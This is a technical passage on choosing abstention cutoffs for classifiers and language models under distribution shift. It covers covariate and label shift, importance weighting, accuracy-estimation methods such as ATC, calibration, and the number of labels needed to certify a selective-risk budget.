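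For a given classifier, a weaker assumption can be enough, since fewer errors on some inputs may offset extra errors on others. ATC relies on this kind of balance, which is still an assumption about the new domain.

### One set of observations, two error rates

The two worlds can be realistic. Garg and colleagues give an example with two bell curves, illustrated here with invented numbers. A blood test gives healthy patients scores around −1 and ill patients scores around +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. In the source hospital, 80% of patients are healthy. The best rule there classifies a patient as ill when the score is above 0.69, and it misclassifies 11.2% of patients.

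Scores are higher at a new hospital, and their distribution is exactly what a mix of 20% healthy and 80% ill patients would produce. This could be label shift, where illness is more common but ill patients score as they did before. It could also be covariate shift, where more patients have high scores but the chance of illness at any given score is unchanged. The model classifies a patient who scores 0.5 as healthy. Of patients with that score, 40% are ill under covariate shift, as at the source hospital, and 92% are ill under label shift.

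| | Source | New hospital, covariate shift | New hospital, label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate when the model answers everything | 11.2% | 18.9% | 31.3% |
| Coverage at a cutoff of 0.9 | 64% | 38% | 38% |
| Selective risk at a cutoff of 0.9 | 3% | 4% | 17% |

The old cutoff of 0.9 stays within a 5% error budget under one explanation, but gives an error rate more than three times the budget under the other. No analysis of the scores can show which explanation is correct, because both predict the same scores. Someone who knows the hospital might be able to tell, for instance if they know an epidemic has started.

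Garg and colleagues state that the two error rates differ for every classifier, but their derivation contains a sign error. The rates are equal if a classifier's dividing line falls in one particular place. The rates do differ for some classifiers, which is enough for the argument.

### Importance weighting

Under either assumption, a user can reuse the graded source answers by counting each one in proportion to how much more common its kind is in the new domain. The exact weight is $q(x,y)/p(x,y)$. If $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$, it reduces to a ratio of inputs, and if $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$, to a ratio of right answers:

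$$\text{covariate shift:}\quad \text{Err}_q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x)\ne y]\right] \qquad\quad \text{label shift:}\quad \text{Err}_q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x)\ne y]\right]$$

The same weights $w$ give the selective risk at any cutoff, which an estimate of overall accuracy does not:

$$R_q(\theta) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_p\big[w\,\mathbf{1}[f(x)\ne y,\ \kappa(x)\ge\theta]\big]}{\mathbb{E}_p\big[w\,\mathbf{1}[\kappa(x)\ge\theta]\big]}$$

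**Weights under covariate shift.** In the earlier example, chemistry's share of the answers in the 0.8s rose from a fifth on the source domain to a half on the new one. Of the 200 source answers in that band, each geography answer therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each chemistry answer gets a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. With these weights, the corrected error rate is 12.5%.

Unequal weights reduce the amount of information in the sample, which is commonly measured by the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$. Here it is 128. If only 2 of the 200 source answers had been about chemistry, each would have a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would fall to about 8. Each of those two answers, if wrong, would add 25 points to the estimated error rate. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives the general relationship,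 in which the effective sample size falls as the average squared weight rises. If the source domain had no chemistry at all, the weight for chemistry would be undefined.

The user must also estimate the weights. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing work assumes that the ratio is bounded or known exactly. A common compromise raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1, which pulls large weights toward 1. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, average over several such powers when fitting a regression, because the best power depends on things the user doesn't know, such as how severe the shift is. Any power below 1 makes the estimate less variable, but the estimate then describes a slightly different distribution from the new domain.

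Long texts are especially hard to weight. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) surveys density ratios for whole sequences, each the product of one ratio per step. If the steps are independent, the average squared ratios also multiply. If the squared ratio for each word averages 1.05, a barely noticeable shift, the squared weight for a 100-word question averages $1.05^{100}$, or about 130. At that level, 13,000 graded source questions are about as informative as 100 from the new domain. Weighting by topic or another short summary avoids this problem, if the summary captures everything about the shift that affects errors.

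**Weights under label shift.** The user doesn't know how common each right answer is in the new domain, but can work it out from the model's own answers. In the drug interaction example, the model says "yes" to 95% of the true "yes" cases and 20% of the true "no" cases. If it says "yes" to 27.5% of the new questions and $\pi$ is the share whose right answer is "yes", then

$$0.95\,\pi + 0.20\,(1-\pi) = 0.275,$$

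so $\pi$ is 10%. The weights are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for "yes" and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for "no", and the weighted error rate is 18.5%, which matches the true accuracy of 81.5%.

With more than two answers, the equations use the whole confusion matrix, the table of how often the model gives each answer when each answer is right, and this matrix must be invertible. A weak model's matrix is close to non-invertible. If the model said "yes" to 55% of true "yes" cases and 50% of true "no" cases, an error of one point in the observed "yes" rate would shift the estimate of $\pi$ by 20 points, compared with 1.3 points for the better model.

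*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compares this method with a maximum-likelihood version that uses the model's full probabilities. The likelihood version reduced the mean squared error of the weights by a factor of 2 to 10, but it needs those probabilities to be calibrated. In a two-class example, its error was proportional to both the miscalibration and the size of the shift. The calibration needed is on the source domain, where the user has labels to check it.

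Source labels can also be a biased selection. For example, a hospital learns the outcome only for patients whom a doctor chose to test. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for this with a second weight, equal to one divided by the probability that a similar case has a label. In tests on hospital records, their estimator tracked the true error more closely than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems. It also assumes that, among patients with the same recorded features, the choice to test was unrelated to the outcome.

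### Why covariate shift alone is too weak

The covariate shift assumption can hold without determining a model's accuracy on the new domain. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The source domain uses only the odd-numbered points, where the right answer is always 0, and the new domain uses only the even-numbered ones. No input occurs in both domains, so no input's right answer has changed, whether the answers at the even points are all 0 or all 1. A model that always answers 0 would have 100% accuracy on the new domain in the first case and 0% in the second. The points can also lie so close together that the two domains look almost identical. A density estimate that smoothed over neighbouring points would then show full overlap and give weights near 1.

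Open-ended questions are in a similar position, because few recur word for word. Covariate shift helps there only if we also assume that the model is about equally likely to be right on similar questions, for some definition of "similar".

Ben-David and colleagues also built a pair of tasks on which weighting has opposite effects. Source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the right answer is 1 except between 0.85 and 0.95, where it is 0. A classifier that answers 1 up to 0.85 and 0 beyond is wrong only above 0.95, on 5% of source inputs. All the new inputs lie above 0.95, so weighting gives an estimated error of 100%. That estimate is correct if the right answers are unchanged, but if they have all changed to 0, the classifier makes no errors on the new inputs. Retraining on the weighted data would fix the classifier in the first case but make it wrong on all the new inputs in the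 second.

### Thresholds that unlabelled data cannot locate

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) extended the argument from accuracy to thresholds. Its system always returns a set of possible answers instead of abstaining, and the set must contain the right answer at least, say, 90% of the time for every class. The system scores how badly each class fits an input and includes the class if the score is below that class's threshold. The right threshold for a class is the 90th percentile of the scores of inputs that truly belong to it.

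Suppose a region $A$ of inputs fits a class $c$ badly. In one world, nothing in $A$ belongs to $c$ and a low threshold is enough, while in another, everything in $A$ belongs to $c$ and the threshold must be higher. The inputs are the same in both worlds, so even unlimited unlabelled data can't show which threshold is needed. If $A$ holds half of the class in the second world, a rule that is safe in both must list $c$ for at least 80% of the inputs in $A$, and all of those listings are unnecessary in the first world.

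A set that lists every class is always safe but useless, like a system that always abstains. The theorem does not cover selective risk, but the two-worlds argument above gives the same conclusion for an abstention cutoff.

Han and colleagues also set a separate threshold for each class on source data and tested the resulting sets on real shifts, with a target of 90%. When the images changed from clip art to photographs, the sets for the worst class contained the right answer 86% of the time, up from 19% with a single shared threshold. When the shift was between two collections of human actions recorded with different sensors, the figure was 0.1% for the worst class and 49% on average over all inputs. The source thresholds did not indicate in advance which result to expect.

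### Assumptions that restore an answer

Han and colleagues stress that their result leaves room for label-free guarantees once an assumption links the two domains. These are the main candidates:

| Assumption | What else must hold | What a user can check without new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The source domain contains every kind of new input | Part of the overlap |
| Label shift | The source domain contains every right answer, and the confusion matrix is invertible | Whether the new inputs look like some mixture of the source classes |
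| The right answers are distributed as before among inputs with the same model output | The source domain contains every kind of output | Whether the outputs overlap |
| One rule from a known family gives the right answers in both domains | The system may abstain | Whether any rule in the family fits the source answers |

The entries in the third column are not reassuring. Ulichney and Coston note that covariate shift cannot be tested directly from the data. Label shift has a consequence that can be checked, but the blood-test scores passed that check perfectly and were equally consistent with covariate shift. Reweighting by confidence band relies on a version of the third assumption, and its errors of 20 points or more on new subpopulations suggest that the assumption often fails there.

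The last row uses abstention itself to avoid the two-worlds problem. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study a learner that imitates an expert, such as a driver. It sees the expert's actions in a training environment, but in a new environment it sees only the situations the expert encountered. The learner keeps the policies that match every recorded action, follows one of them, and stops when any of a small, well-chosen group of the others would act differently. It stops because the data don't show which policy matches the expert in that situation.

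The resulting policy rarely stops in the training environment. In the new environment, it does nearly as well as the expert until it stops, however the dynamics have changed. The basic version of the guarantee requires the same expert in both environments and a finite family of policies that includes the expert's. For question answering, the equivalent would be a known family of rules that includes one that answers every question correctly, which is hard to write down.

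### What a small labelled check buys

Labels from the new domain replace all of these assumptions with a weaker one, that future questions will resemble the graded ones. The user fixes a cutoff, draws $n$ questions at random from those the system would answer, and grades the answers. If the selective risk were above $\alpha$, the chance of finding no errors would be less than $(1-\alpha)^n$. Requiring this chance to be at most $\delta$ gives

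$$(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

At 95% confidence, a 5% budget requires $\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.95 = 58.4$, or 59 graded answers. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound from the first section with no errors. The same bound gives the number of labels needed when the sample does contain errors:

| Errors found | 10% budget | 5% budget | 1% budget |
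|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The user has to choose a row before grading, because starting with 59 answers and adding 34 more after finding an error gives a bad cutoff a second chance to pass.

If 120 of the 550 answers are wrong, a sample of 59 would almost never be free of errors. If only 20 are wrong, the system's risk is within the limit, but the sample would still be free of errors only 10% of the time. The smallest check therefore suits systems whose risk is far below the limit. Many more labels are needed to show that a system close to the limit is within it.

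Trying several cutoffs costs more because each one is another chance for a bad cutoff to pass by luck. If a user tests ten bad cutoffs on separate samples, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of cutoffs $K$, as Dong and Shinnou do, restores the guarantee and changes the requirement to

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{-\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

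For a 5% budget, that requires 104 graded answers above each of 10 cutoffs, or 149 above each of 100. The number grows only with the logarithm of $K$, but the strictest cutoffs need just as many graded answers as the others, and fewer questions score above them. The strictest-first search that Angelopoulos and Bates use avoids the division because it stops at the first failure.

Han and colleagues face the same labeling requirement with many classes. For a 10% miss rate, making claims about 60 classes at once raises the minimum from 29 labels per class to 74, or 4,440 in all. Locating every threshold to within $\varepsilon$, rather than just finding valid ones, takes a number of labels proportional to $K\varepsilon^{-2}\log K$, where $K$ is now the number of classes.

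New labels can also improve the confidence score. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) splits a small labelled sample in two. It uses one part to train a second model that predicts where the original model fails, and the other to set the threshold for prediction sets. The sets then contain the right answer at the promised average rate, without any assumption about how the domain shifted. The labels used to train the second model cannot also count toward this guarantee.

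### The reply from regularity

The proofs above cover all conceivable shifts, including ones where the right answers change for no reason. Defenders of label-free estimates can accept the proofs and still object that real shifts may be far more regular. As evidence, they can point out that accuracy on a new domain rose linearly with accuracy on the original domain across hundreds of models on several benchmarks, and that ATC's estimates came within about 2 points of true accuracy on many image shifts.

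Theorists have made related objections. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) argues that a well-known hardness result for adapting to new domains is irrelevant to the tasks that matter, which are those a learner could master efficiently without the shift. Ben-David and Urner proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the amount of data needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. They also found settings where most of that data can be unlabelled, so unlabelled inputs from the new domain provably help.

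The objection is reasonable, but it turns a mathematical question into an empirical one about which shifts occur. Answering that question requires evidence from many domains, because a thousand questions from one new domain test an estimator on only one shift. The formula for labels also applies to domains. To claim with 95% confidence that an estimator stays within a stated tolerance on at least 95% of similar domains, a researcher needs 59 domains without a failure. The comparison by Yu and colleagues used 29 domains, which would have supported the claim for only 90% of similar domains even if no method had failed. The best methods did fail on several.

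Those domains would also have to resemble a random draw from the shifts that users face, and benchmark collections don't, because researchers pick datasets that are available and interesting. Researchers should record the estimates before anyone sees the labels, then test whether selective risk stayed within the allowed limit at the chosen cutoff, since an estimate of overall accuracy can be good even when the model makes too many confident errors. Finally, users need a way to tell without labels whether a new domain is of the regular kind. A straight agreement line is the best candidate so far, but it gave no warning on CIFAR-10.2.

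## Turning an accuracy estimate into a cutoff

In the running example, ATC's estimate implies 180 wrong answers among the 1,000 new ones, but the error budget covers only the questions the system answers. At a cutoff of 0.8, the system answers 550 questions and may get at most 27 wrong. Whether it stays within that limit depends on how many of the 180 errors score above 0.8, which can't be determined from the total alone.

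### Bounds from overall accuracy alone

If the model errs on a share $E$ of all questions and the system answers a share $c$, the selective risk $R$ must satisfy

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{E-(1-c)}{c}\right) \;\le\; R \;\le\; \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{E}{c}\right).$$

Selective risk reaches its upper limit when every error is among the answered questions, and its lower limit when the system abstains on as many errors as it can. If $E$ is 18% and $c$ is 55%, selective risk can be anywhere from 0 to 33%.

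The upper limit fits the budget only if $E$ is at most $\alpha c$. Since $c$ can't exceed 1, $E$ must itself be within the budget. We can therefore use overall accuracy alone to show that a cutoff meets the budget only when the model already meets it without abstaining.

Rabanser and Papernot use the lower limit on selective risk as a benchmark for abstention. An accuracy estimate of 82% is compatible both with a perfect ranking, in which every right answer scores above every wrong one, and with scores that are pure noise. With a perfect ranking, the model could answer 86% of the questions and get 5% of those answers wrong. If the scores were pure noise, selective risk would be 18% at every cutoff, and no cutoff would meet the 5% budget.

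Overall accuracy does limit marginal risk, which is averaged over all incoming questions and counts an abstention as harmless. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) treats marginal risk and selective risk as separate targets. For right-or-wrong answers, marginal risk is $cR$, so it never exceeds $E$. But it is a weak guarantee for someone reading the answers. A system that answers 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 50 of those wrong has a marginal risk of 5% and a selective risk of 50%.

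### Why the ATC threshold is not a cutoff

ATC also produces a confidence threshold, 0.62 in the running example, but abstaining below it would exceed the risk budget even on the source domain. There, 900 answers score above 0.62 and about 65 of them are wrong, a selective risk of 7.2%.

ATC's accuracy estimate is correct when as many wrong answers score above its threshold as right answers score below it, but a good abstention cutoff has few wrong answers above it, however many right answers fall below. The two aims coincide only when the ranking is perfect, with no wrong answers above the threshold and no right answers below it. On the new domain, 820 answers score above 0.62. If each confidence band had the same error rate as on the source domain, about 77 of them (9.4%) would be wrong.

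The threshold also does not depend on the budget $\alpha$. A user who lowers $\alpha$ from 5% to 1% needs a stricter cutoff, but the ATC threshold stays at 0.62.

### Where the extra errors fall

Turning a total number of errors into a cutoff requires an assumption about how the errors are distributed across confidence bands. The simplest assumption is that each band keeps its source error rate, which requires only the new counts and no accuracy estimate. The 550 answers scoring 0.8 or more would then include 7 + 16 = 23 errors, a selective risk of 4.2%, so a cutoff of 0.8 passes. If errors are spread evenly within each band, the system could also answer the 45 highest-scoring questions in the 0.7s, which lowers the cutoff to about 0.77.

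Unchanged band rates imply about 141 errors in total, while ATC estimates 180. A user who believes ATC has to place another 39 errors somewhere. One option is to raise every band's error rate by the same factor. If $r_b$ is the source error rate in band $b$, $n_b$ the number of new answers there, $n$ the number of new questions and $\widehat E$ the estimated error rate, the factor is

$$\lambda = \frac{n\,\widehat E}{\sum_b n_b\, r_b},$$

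which is 180/141, or 1.28. The top band's error rate rises from 2% to 2.6%, and that of the 0.8s from 8% to 10.2%. A cutoff of 0.8 now gives 5.3%, just over the budget, so the cutoff moves up to about 0.82 and coverage falls to 51%.

Another option is to spread the 39 errors evenly over all 1,000 answers, which adds 3.9 percentage points to every band's error rate. A third is to multiply each band's accuracy by the ratio of new to source accuracy, 0.82/0.90. Under either rule, even the most confident answers have an error rate above the budget.

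| Rule for the new domain | Error rate at 0.9 and up | Selective risk at 0.8 | Cutoff for a 5% budget | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each band keeps its source error rate | 2.0% | 4.2% | 0.77 | 60% |
| Scale error rates to an 18% total | 2.6% | 5.3% | 0.82 | 51% |
| Spread the extra errors evenly | 5.9% | 8.1% | none | 0% |
| Multiply each band's accuracy by 0.82/0.90 | 10.7% | 12.7% | none | 0% |

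Coverage depends more on the rule for turning the accuracy estimate into a cutoff than on the estimate itself. When the user scales error rates, the earlier accuracy estimates of 79%, 82%, 85% and 86% give coverage between 45% and 60%. Keeping the estimate at 82% and changing the rule can reduce coverage from 51% to 0%.

The best rule depends on how the new domain differs. Scaling error rates suits a domain where the extra mistakes occur mainly on questions where the model already has low confidence. Multiplying accuracies suits one where answers go out of date regardless of confidence. If 9% of the right answers in every band become wrong, each band keeps 91% of its accuracy, and the most confident band loses the largest number of right answers.

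### The procedure

The user fixes the confidence bands and a grid of candidate cutoffs in advance, then proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the error rate $r_b$ of each band from the graded source answers.
2. Score the new questions and count the answers $n_b$ in each band.
3. Estimate the error rate $\widehat E$ on the new domain and add a safety margin $m$.
4. Choose a rule for the new band rates $r'_b$. Keeping them sets $r'_b = r_b$. Scaling errors sets $r'_b = \lambda r_b$, capped at 1, with $\widehat E + m$ in place of $\widehat E$. Scaling accuracy sets $r'_b = 1 - \rho(1-r_b)$, where $\rho$ is the estimated new accuracy, $1-\widehat E-m$, divided by the source accuracy.
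5. For each candidate cutoff $\theta$, compute

$$\widehat R(\theta) = \frac{\sum_{b \ge \theta} n_b\, r'_b}{\sum_{b \ge \theta} n_b}.$$

6. Use the lowest cutoff with $\widehat R(\theta) \le \alpha$. If there is none, abstain on everything until labels are available.

Step 4 contains the assumption, and the user should choose its rule before seeing how much coverage each rule allows. A user who keeps the source rates can still use $\widehat E$ as a check. If the accuracy estimate implies many more errors than $\sum_b n_b r_b$, then the estimate, the source rates, or both are wrong.

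### Calibration by estimated accuracy

The rule that multiplies accuracies comes from work on calibration. Penso and Goldberger (2024), in *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy*, wanted to fit a temperature to a new domain without labels. Fitting it to average calibration error requires only the accuracy of each group of answers, not the correctness of each answer. They estimate the accuracy of group $m$ as

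$$\widehat A_{\text{new},m} = A_{\text{source},m}\cdot\frac{\widehat A_{\text{new}}}{A_{\text{source}}}$$

and search for the temperature that brings average confidence in each group closest to this figure.

They sort each domain's answers by confidence, cut the list into groups of equal size, and match the groups by rank, so the most confident tenth of the new answers corresponds to the most confident tenth of the source answers. Applying the formula to fixed confidence bands instead would count the fall in confidence twice, once in the new band counts and again in the ratio. In the running example, that would imply 217 errors instead of the 180 that matching by rank gives.

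It still doesn't give a usable cutoff. The top half of the source answers is 98% accurate, so the estimated accuracy of the top half of the new answers is 98% × 0.82/0.90 = 89.3%, which again leaves 10.7% wrong. With these groups, no cutoff can meet a 5% error budget unless estimated accuracy on the new domain is at least 87.2%, and all four estimates in the running example are lower.

Penso and Goldberger tested the method on image networks that had already been adapted to the new domain using unlabelled images. The table gives the average calibration error, in percentage points, over three adaptation methods. Office-Home and DomainNet contain pictures in several styles, while VisDA has synthetic images as the source and real ones as the new domain. The accuracy estimates come from a regression by Deng and Zheng, which predicts accuracy from how far a dataset's features are from those of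 the source data.

| Temperature fitted to | Office-Home | VisDA | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No temperature scaling | 28.4 | 31.6 | 16.7 |
| Source labels | 15.3 | 22.9 | 10.9 |
| Rescaled groups, estimated accuracy | 8.7 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| Rescaled groups, true accuracy | 6.2 | 2.3 | 5.8 |
| New-domain labels | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

The method reduced calibration error far below the level reached with source labels, even though the accuracy estimates were off by 3 to 5 points. ATC's estimates also worked, with calibration errors of 10.1, 5.7 and 8.0 points.

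The last two rows separate the two sources of error. On VisDA, knowing the true overall accuracy is almost as good as having labels, so one ratio for all groups must be nearly right there. On DomainNet, knowing the true accuracy reduces the error only from 7.2 points to 5.8, while having labels reduces it to 1.3. Most of the remaining error comes from assuming that all groups lose accuracy in the same proportion, and a better accuracy estimate would not remove it.

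Penso and Goldberger measured calibration and did not set cutoffs. A user could estimate the selective risk at each cutoff by averaging one minus the calibrated score over the answers above it. But a calibration error of 7 to 9 points, averaged over all groups, is larger than a 5% budget, and the average doesn't show how large the error is in the most confident group.

### Estimating risk on the answered questions directly

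A user can apply an estimator only to the questions above a candidate cutoff, which avoids having to divide an overall estimate between the questions above and below it. Importance weights already work this way, since they give selective risk at any cutoff. The other estimators need some adjustment.

The user refits the ATC threshold for each cutoff. At a cutoff of 0.8, the source domain has 700 answered questions and 26 errors, so 26 of those 700 answers must score below the new threshold. If the scores between 0.8 and 0.9 are evenly spread, the threshold is 0.813. On the new domain, 26 of the 550 answered questions score between 0.80 and 0.813, which gives an estimated risk of 4.7%, so the cutoff passes. At a cutoff of 0.7, the same calculation gives 7.9%.

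This version has a serious weakness because it estimates errors from the number of answers scoring just above the cutoff, on the assumption that these balance the errors among higher-scoring answers. If a new kind of question produces wrong answers scored at 0.95, they enlarge the answered set without adding to the estimated errors, so the estimated risk falls.

There is little direct evidence on how well ATC works on subsets, but Li and colleagues tested its estimates of sensitivity and precision. Sensitivity is the share of a class that the model recognizes, and precision is the accuracy among inputs that the model assigns to a class. Precision resembles selective accuracy because the model's output determines which inputs count. On one CIFAR-10 shift, ATC's estimates of these two measures were off by about 17 points on average. Using a separate threshold for each class cut the average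 error to 8.5 points.

**Agreement.** Selecting questions by one model's confidence favours that model, so the disagreement rate among the answered questions can overstate its selective risk. Suppose it is wrong on 15 of the 550 answered questions and the second model is wrong on 33 others. They disagree on 48, or 8.7%, while the first model's selective risk is 2.7%. Selecting by the two models' average confidence would treat them more equally. With either selection method, counting disagreements misses errors that both models share, and confident errors may well be shared.

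Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, use disagreement to identify a model's wrong answers. They train an ensemble on the source data and flag a new input when too few members agree with the model. They then give each flagged input a provisional label different from the model's answer, train a new ensemble with those labels, and repeat. Each round should find errors that the previous ensemble missed.

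Flags suit abstention because a user can count them above any cutoff. Let $W$ be the set of wrong answers, $F$ the flagged answers and $S$ the answered questions. Then

$$\left|\,R(\theta) - \frac{|F \cap S|}{|S|}\,\right| \;\le\; \frac{|W \,\triangle\, F|}{|S|},$$

where $W \triangle F$ contains the missed errors and the false alarms. If the flags are mistaken on 20 of the 1,000 new questions, the estimate at a cutoff of 0.8 is off by at most 20/550, or 3.6 points. An accurate total gives no such protection, since 50 missed errors and 50 false alarms cancel out in the total but may lie on opposite sides of the cutoff.

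Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the number of mistaken flags under three conditions. The ensemble must be right where the model is right, it must keep disagreeing with the model on inputs already flagged, and on the model's unflagged errors its members must either be right or disagree with one another. The last condition fails when the whole ensemble learns the same shortcut. Across 59 image and text tasks, the method estimated accuracy and detected errors better than earlier methods. On iWildCam, the wildlife photographs on which ATC was off by 12 points, it cut the estimation error by at least 70% relative to the methods they compared it with.

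**The disagreement bound.** A critic trained only on answered questions gives an upper bound on selective risk, provided its assumption holds for those questions. The bound is hard to use because its sampling term is large. With 700 answered source questions and 550 new ones, that term alone is 13.2 points at $\delta = 0.01$. Source risk at a cutoff of 0.8 is 3.7%, which leaves 1.3 points of the 5% budget. Even if the critic found no discrepancy, reducing the sampling term to 1.3 points would take about 70,000 answered questions from each domain.

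### Estimation error, search and safety margins

The effect of an error in estimated accuracy on selective risk depends on where the unexpected errors fall. If scaling is the right rule, selective risk at any cutoff rises in proportion to the overall error rate. A cutoff chosen to give exactly 5% selective risk at an estimated error rate of 18% would then give 5.6% if the true rate is 20%. If the user had instead chosen the cutoff using unchanged band rates, which give an overall error rate of 14.1%, the selective risk would be 7.1%.

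Selective risk rises much more in the worst case, where all the additional errors fall among the answered questions. An additional error share $e$ then adds $e/c$ to selective risk. At 51% coverage, two more points of overall error can add 3.9 points. A stricter cutoff doesn't help, because $e/c$ grows as coverage shrinks. At a cutoff of 0.9, estimated risk is only 2.6%, but the same two points could add 5.7.

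The source band rates are also estimates. Ten errors in 500 answers is a 2% error rate, with an upper bound of about 3.4% at 95% confidence. Multiplying that bound by 1.28 gives 4.3%, so a cutoff of 0.9 still passes. If the user tests ten cutoffs and wants 95% confidence in all of them together, the upper bound rises to about 4.2%, or 5.4% after scaling, and the cutoff fails. These figures don't yet include any error in the accuracy estimate.

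*Learn then Test* (2021) guards against cutoffs that pass by luck by applying an exact binomial test to each one on labelled data. Its ImageNet experiment leaves out cutoffs with fewer than 25 answered examples. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead bounds the extra error that searching for a cutoff can introduce. The bound depends on how sensitive the chosen cutoff is to changes in the calibration data, which a user can estimate by resampling. Both methods deal with sampling luck, but neither addresses the assumption in step 4.

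*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how uncertainty affects the choice of a cutoff that must meet an error budget and leave at least a minimum share of new questions answered. Its certificates are based on graded answers from the source domain, reweighted under covariate shift. In 1,024 simulated settings, a certificate using the true weights approved a cutoff in 583, while one using estimated weights and allowing for estimation error approved a cutoff in only 8. Neither approved a bad cutoff. A plug-in rule, which treats estimates as exact, proposed cutoffs in all 1,024 settings and failed significantly more often than permitted in 662.

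In one of these comparisons, the cautious certificate needed 64 times as much data as the one with known weights, about a million examples instead of 16,000. The two also differed in other ways, so estimating the weights doesn't explain the whole difference. The data requirement also grows about fourfold each time the gap between the required coverage and the best achievable coverage is halved.

A safety margin is the simpler remedy. If a user scales error rates and plans for 20% errors instead of 18%, the cutoff rises from 0.82 to 0.84 and coverage falls by about four points. Planning for 30%, which allows for estimation errors as large as those ATC made on many new subpopulations, raises the cutoff to 0.89 and leaves 37% coverage. That loss of coverage is moderate for a 12-point margin, but only because the scaling rule assigns most of the extra errors to the lower bands.

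A margin can even increase selective risk. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes that rejecting more inputs usually lowers selective risk, but not always. Suppose that, because of a new subpopulation, 60 of the 350 answers scored at 0.9 or more are wrong, but only 10 of the 200 scored in the 0.8s are. Selective risk is then 12.7% at a cutoff of 0.8 and 17.1% at a cutoff of 0.9.

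### Cutoffs set without labels from the new domain

Few experiments have measured selective risk at a cutoff chosen this way. Research on label-free estimation mostly compares estimated accuracy with true accuracy over whole datasets, while research on abstention mostly assumes the domain stays the same. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) describes covariate shift as relatively underexplored in selective classification.

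Liu and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests. They used SQuAD as the source domain and NewsQA, with 4,212 test questions, as the new domain. The system had to answer at least 60% of the questions with at most 10% errors. An answer counted as correct if its word-overlap F1 with a reference answer was at least 0.5. For each of two language models, they chose a cutoff on each of 1,000 resamples.

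| | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Resamples in which the plug-in rule proposed a cutoff | 999 | 1 |
| Average selective risk at those cutoffs | 27.8% | 21.9% |
| Resamples in which the cautious certificate approved a cutoff | 0 | 0 |
| Highest coverage with at most 10% errors, found with labels | 5.0% | 20.9% |

Every cutoff from the plug-in rule exceeded the budget by a factor of more than two. The cautious certificate's refusals were correct, because the labels later showed that neither model could come close to 60% coverage within the budget. But these refusals are weak evidence that the method works well, since it also refused nearly everything in the simulations. Neither method started from an estimate of overall accuracy, so the test does not show how scaled error rates or a refitted ATC threshold would have performed.

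Other tests applied a source cutoff unchanged. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) set a cutoff on school science questions split equally among easy, medium and hard, then raised the share of hard questions to half. With a 10% risk budget, the language model Qwen3-4B had an average selective risk of 9.9% and exceeded the budget in 47% of trials. Setting a separate cutoff for each difficulty group lowered the average risk to 3.4%, and none of the 500 trials exceeded the budget.

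Salem and colleagues defined their difficulty groups as bands of the model's own confidence score, so a user can measure the new mix of groups without labels. Each band also keeps its error rate by construction, so the first rule in the table above would be exactly right apart from sampling error. When they instead defined difficulty by another model's score, the single cutoff still failed in 31% to 39% of trials across three models, compared with 2% to 7% for separate cutoffs. A user would then need the second model's scores to measure the change in mix, and the error rates in the first model's confidence bands could change.

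An unchanged cutoff can also work. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reduced the evidence available to a model from 18 video frames to 6. With a cutoff of about 0.71, selective risk was 9.4% before the change and 9.3% after it, while coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. The model's confidence fell by about the right amount, as unchanged band rates would require. The 9.3% figure comes from only 161 answered questions, so the true risk could differ by several percentage points. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, transferred cutoffs came closest to their target risk when that target was low.

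### Ranking as a limit on any cutoff

Poor ranking limited what any cutoff could achieve in the NewsQA test. Even the best cutoff for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, chosen using the labels, let the system answer only 21% of questions within the 10% error budget. At the one cutoff that the plug-in rule proposed, the system answered 61.4% of questions and got 78.1% of those right, so the model had right answers to at least 48% of all questions. If it had ranked those answers above its errors, the system could have answered at least 53% of questions within the budget, more than twice as many.

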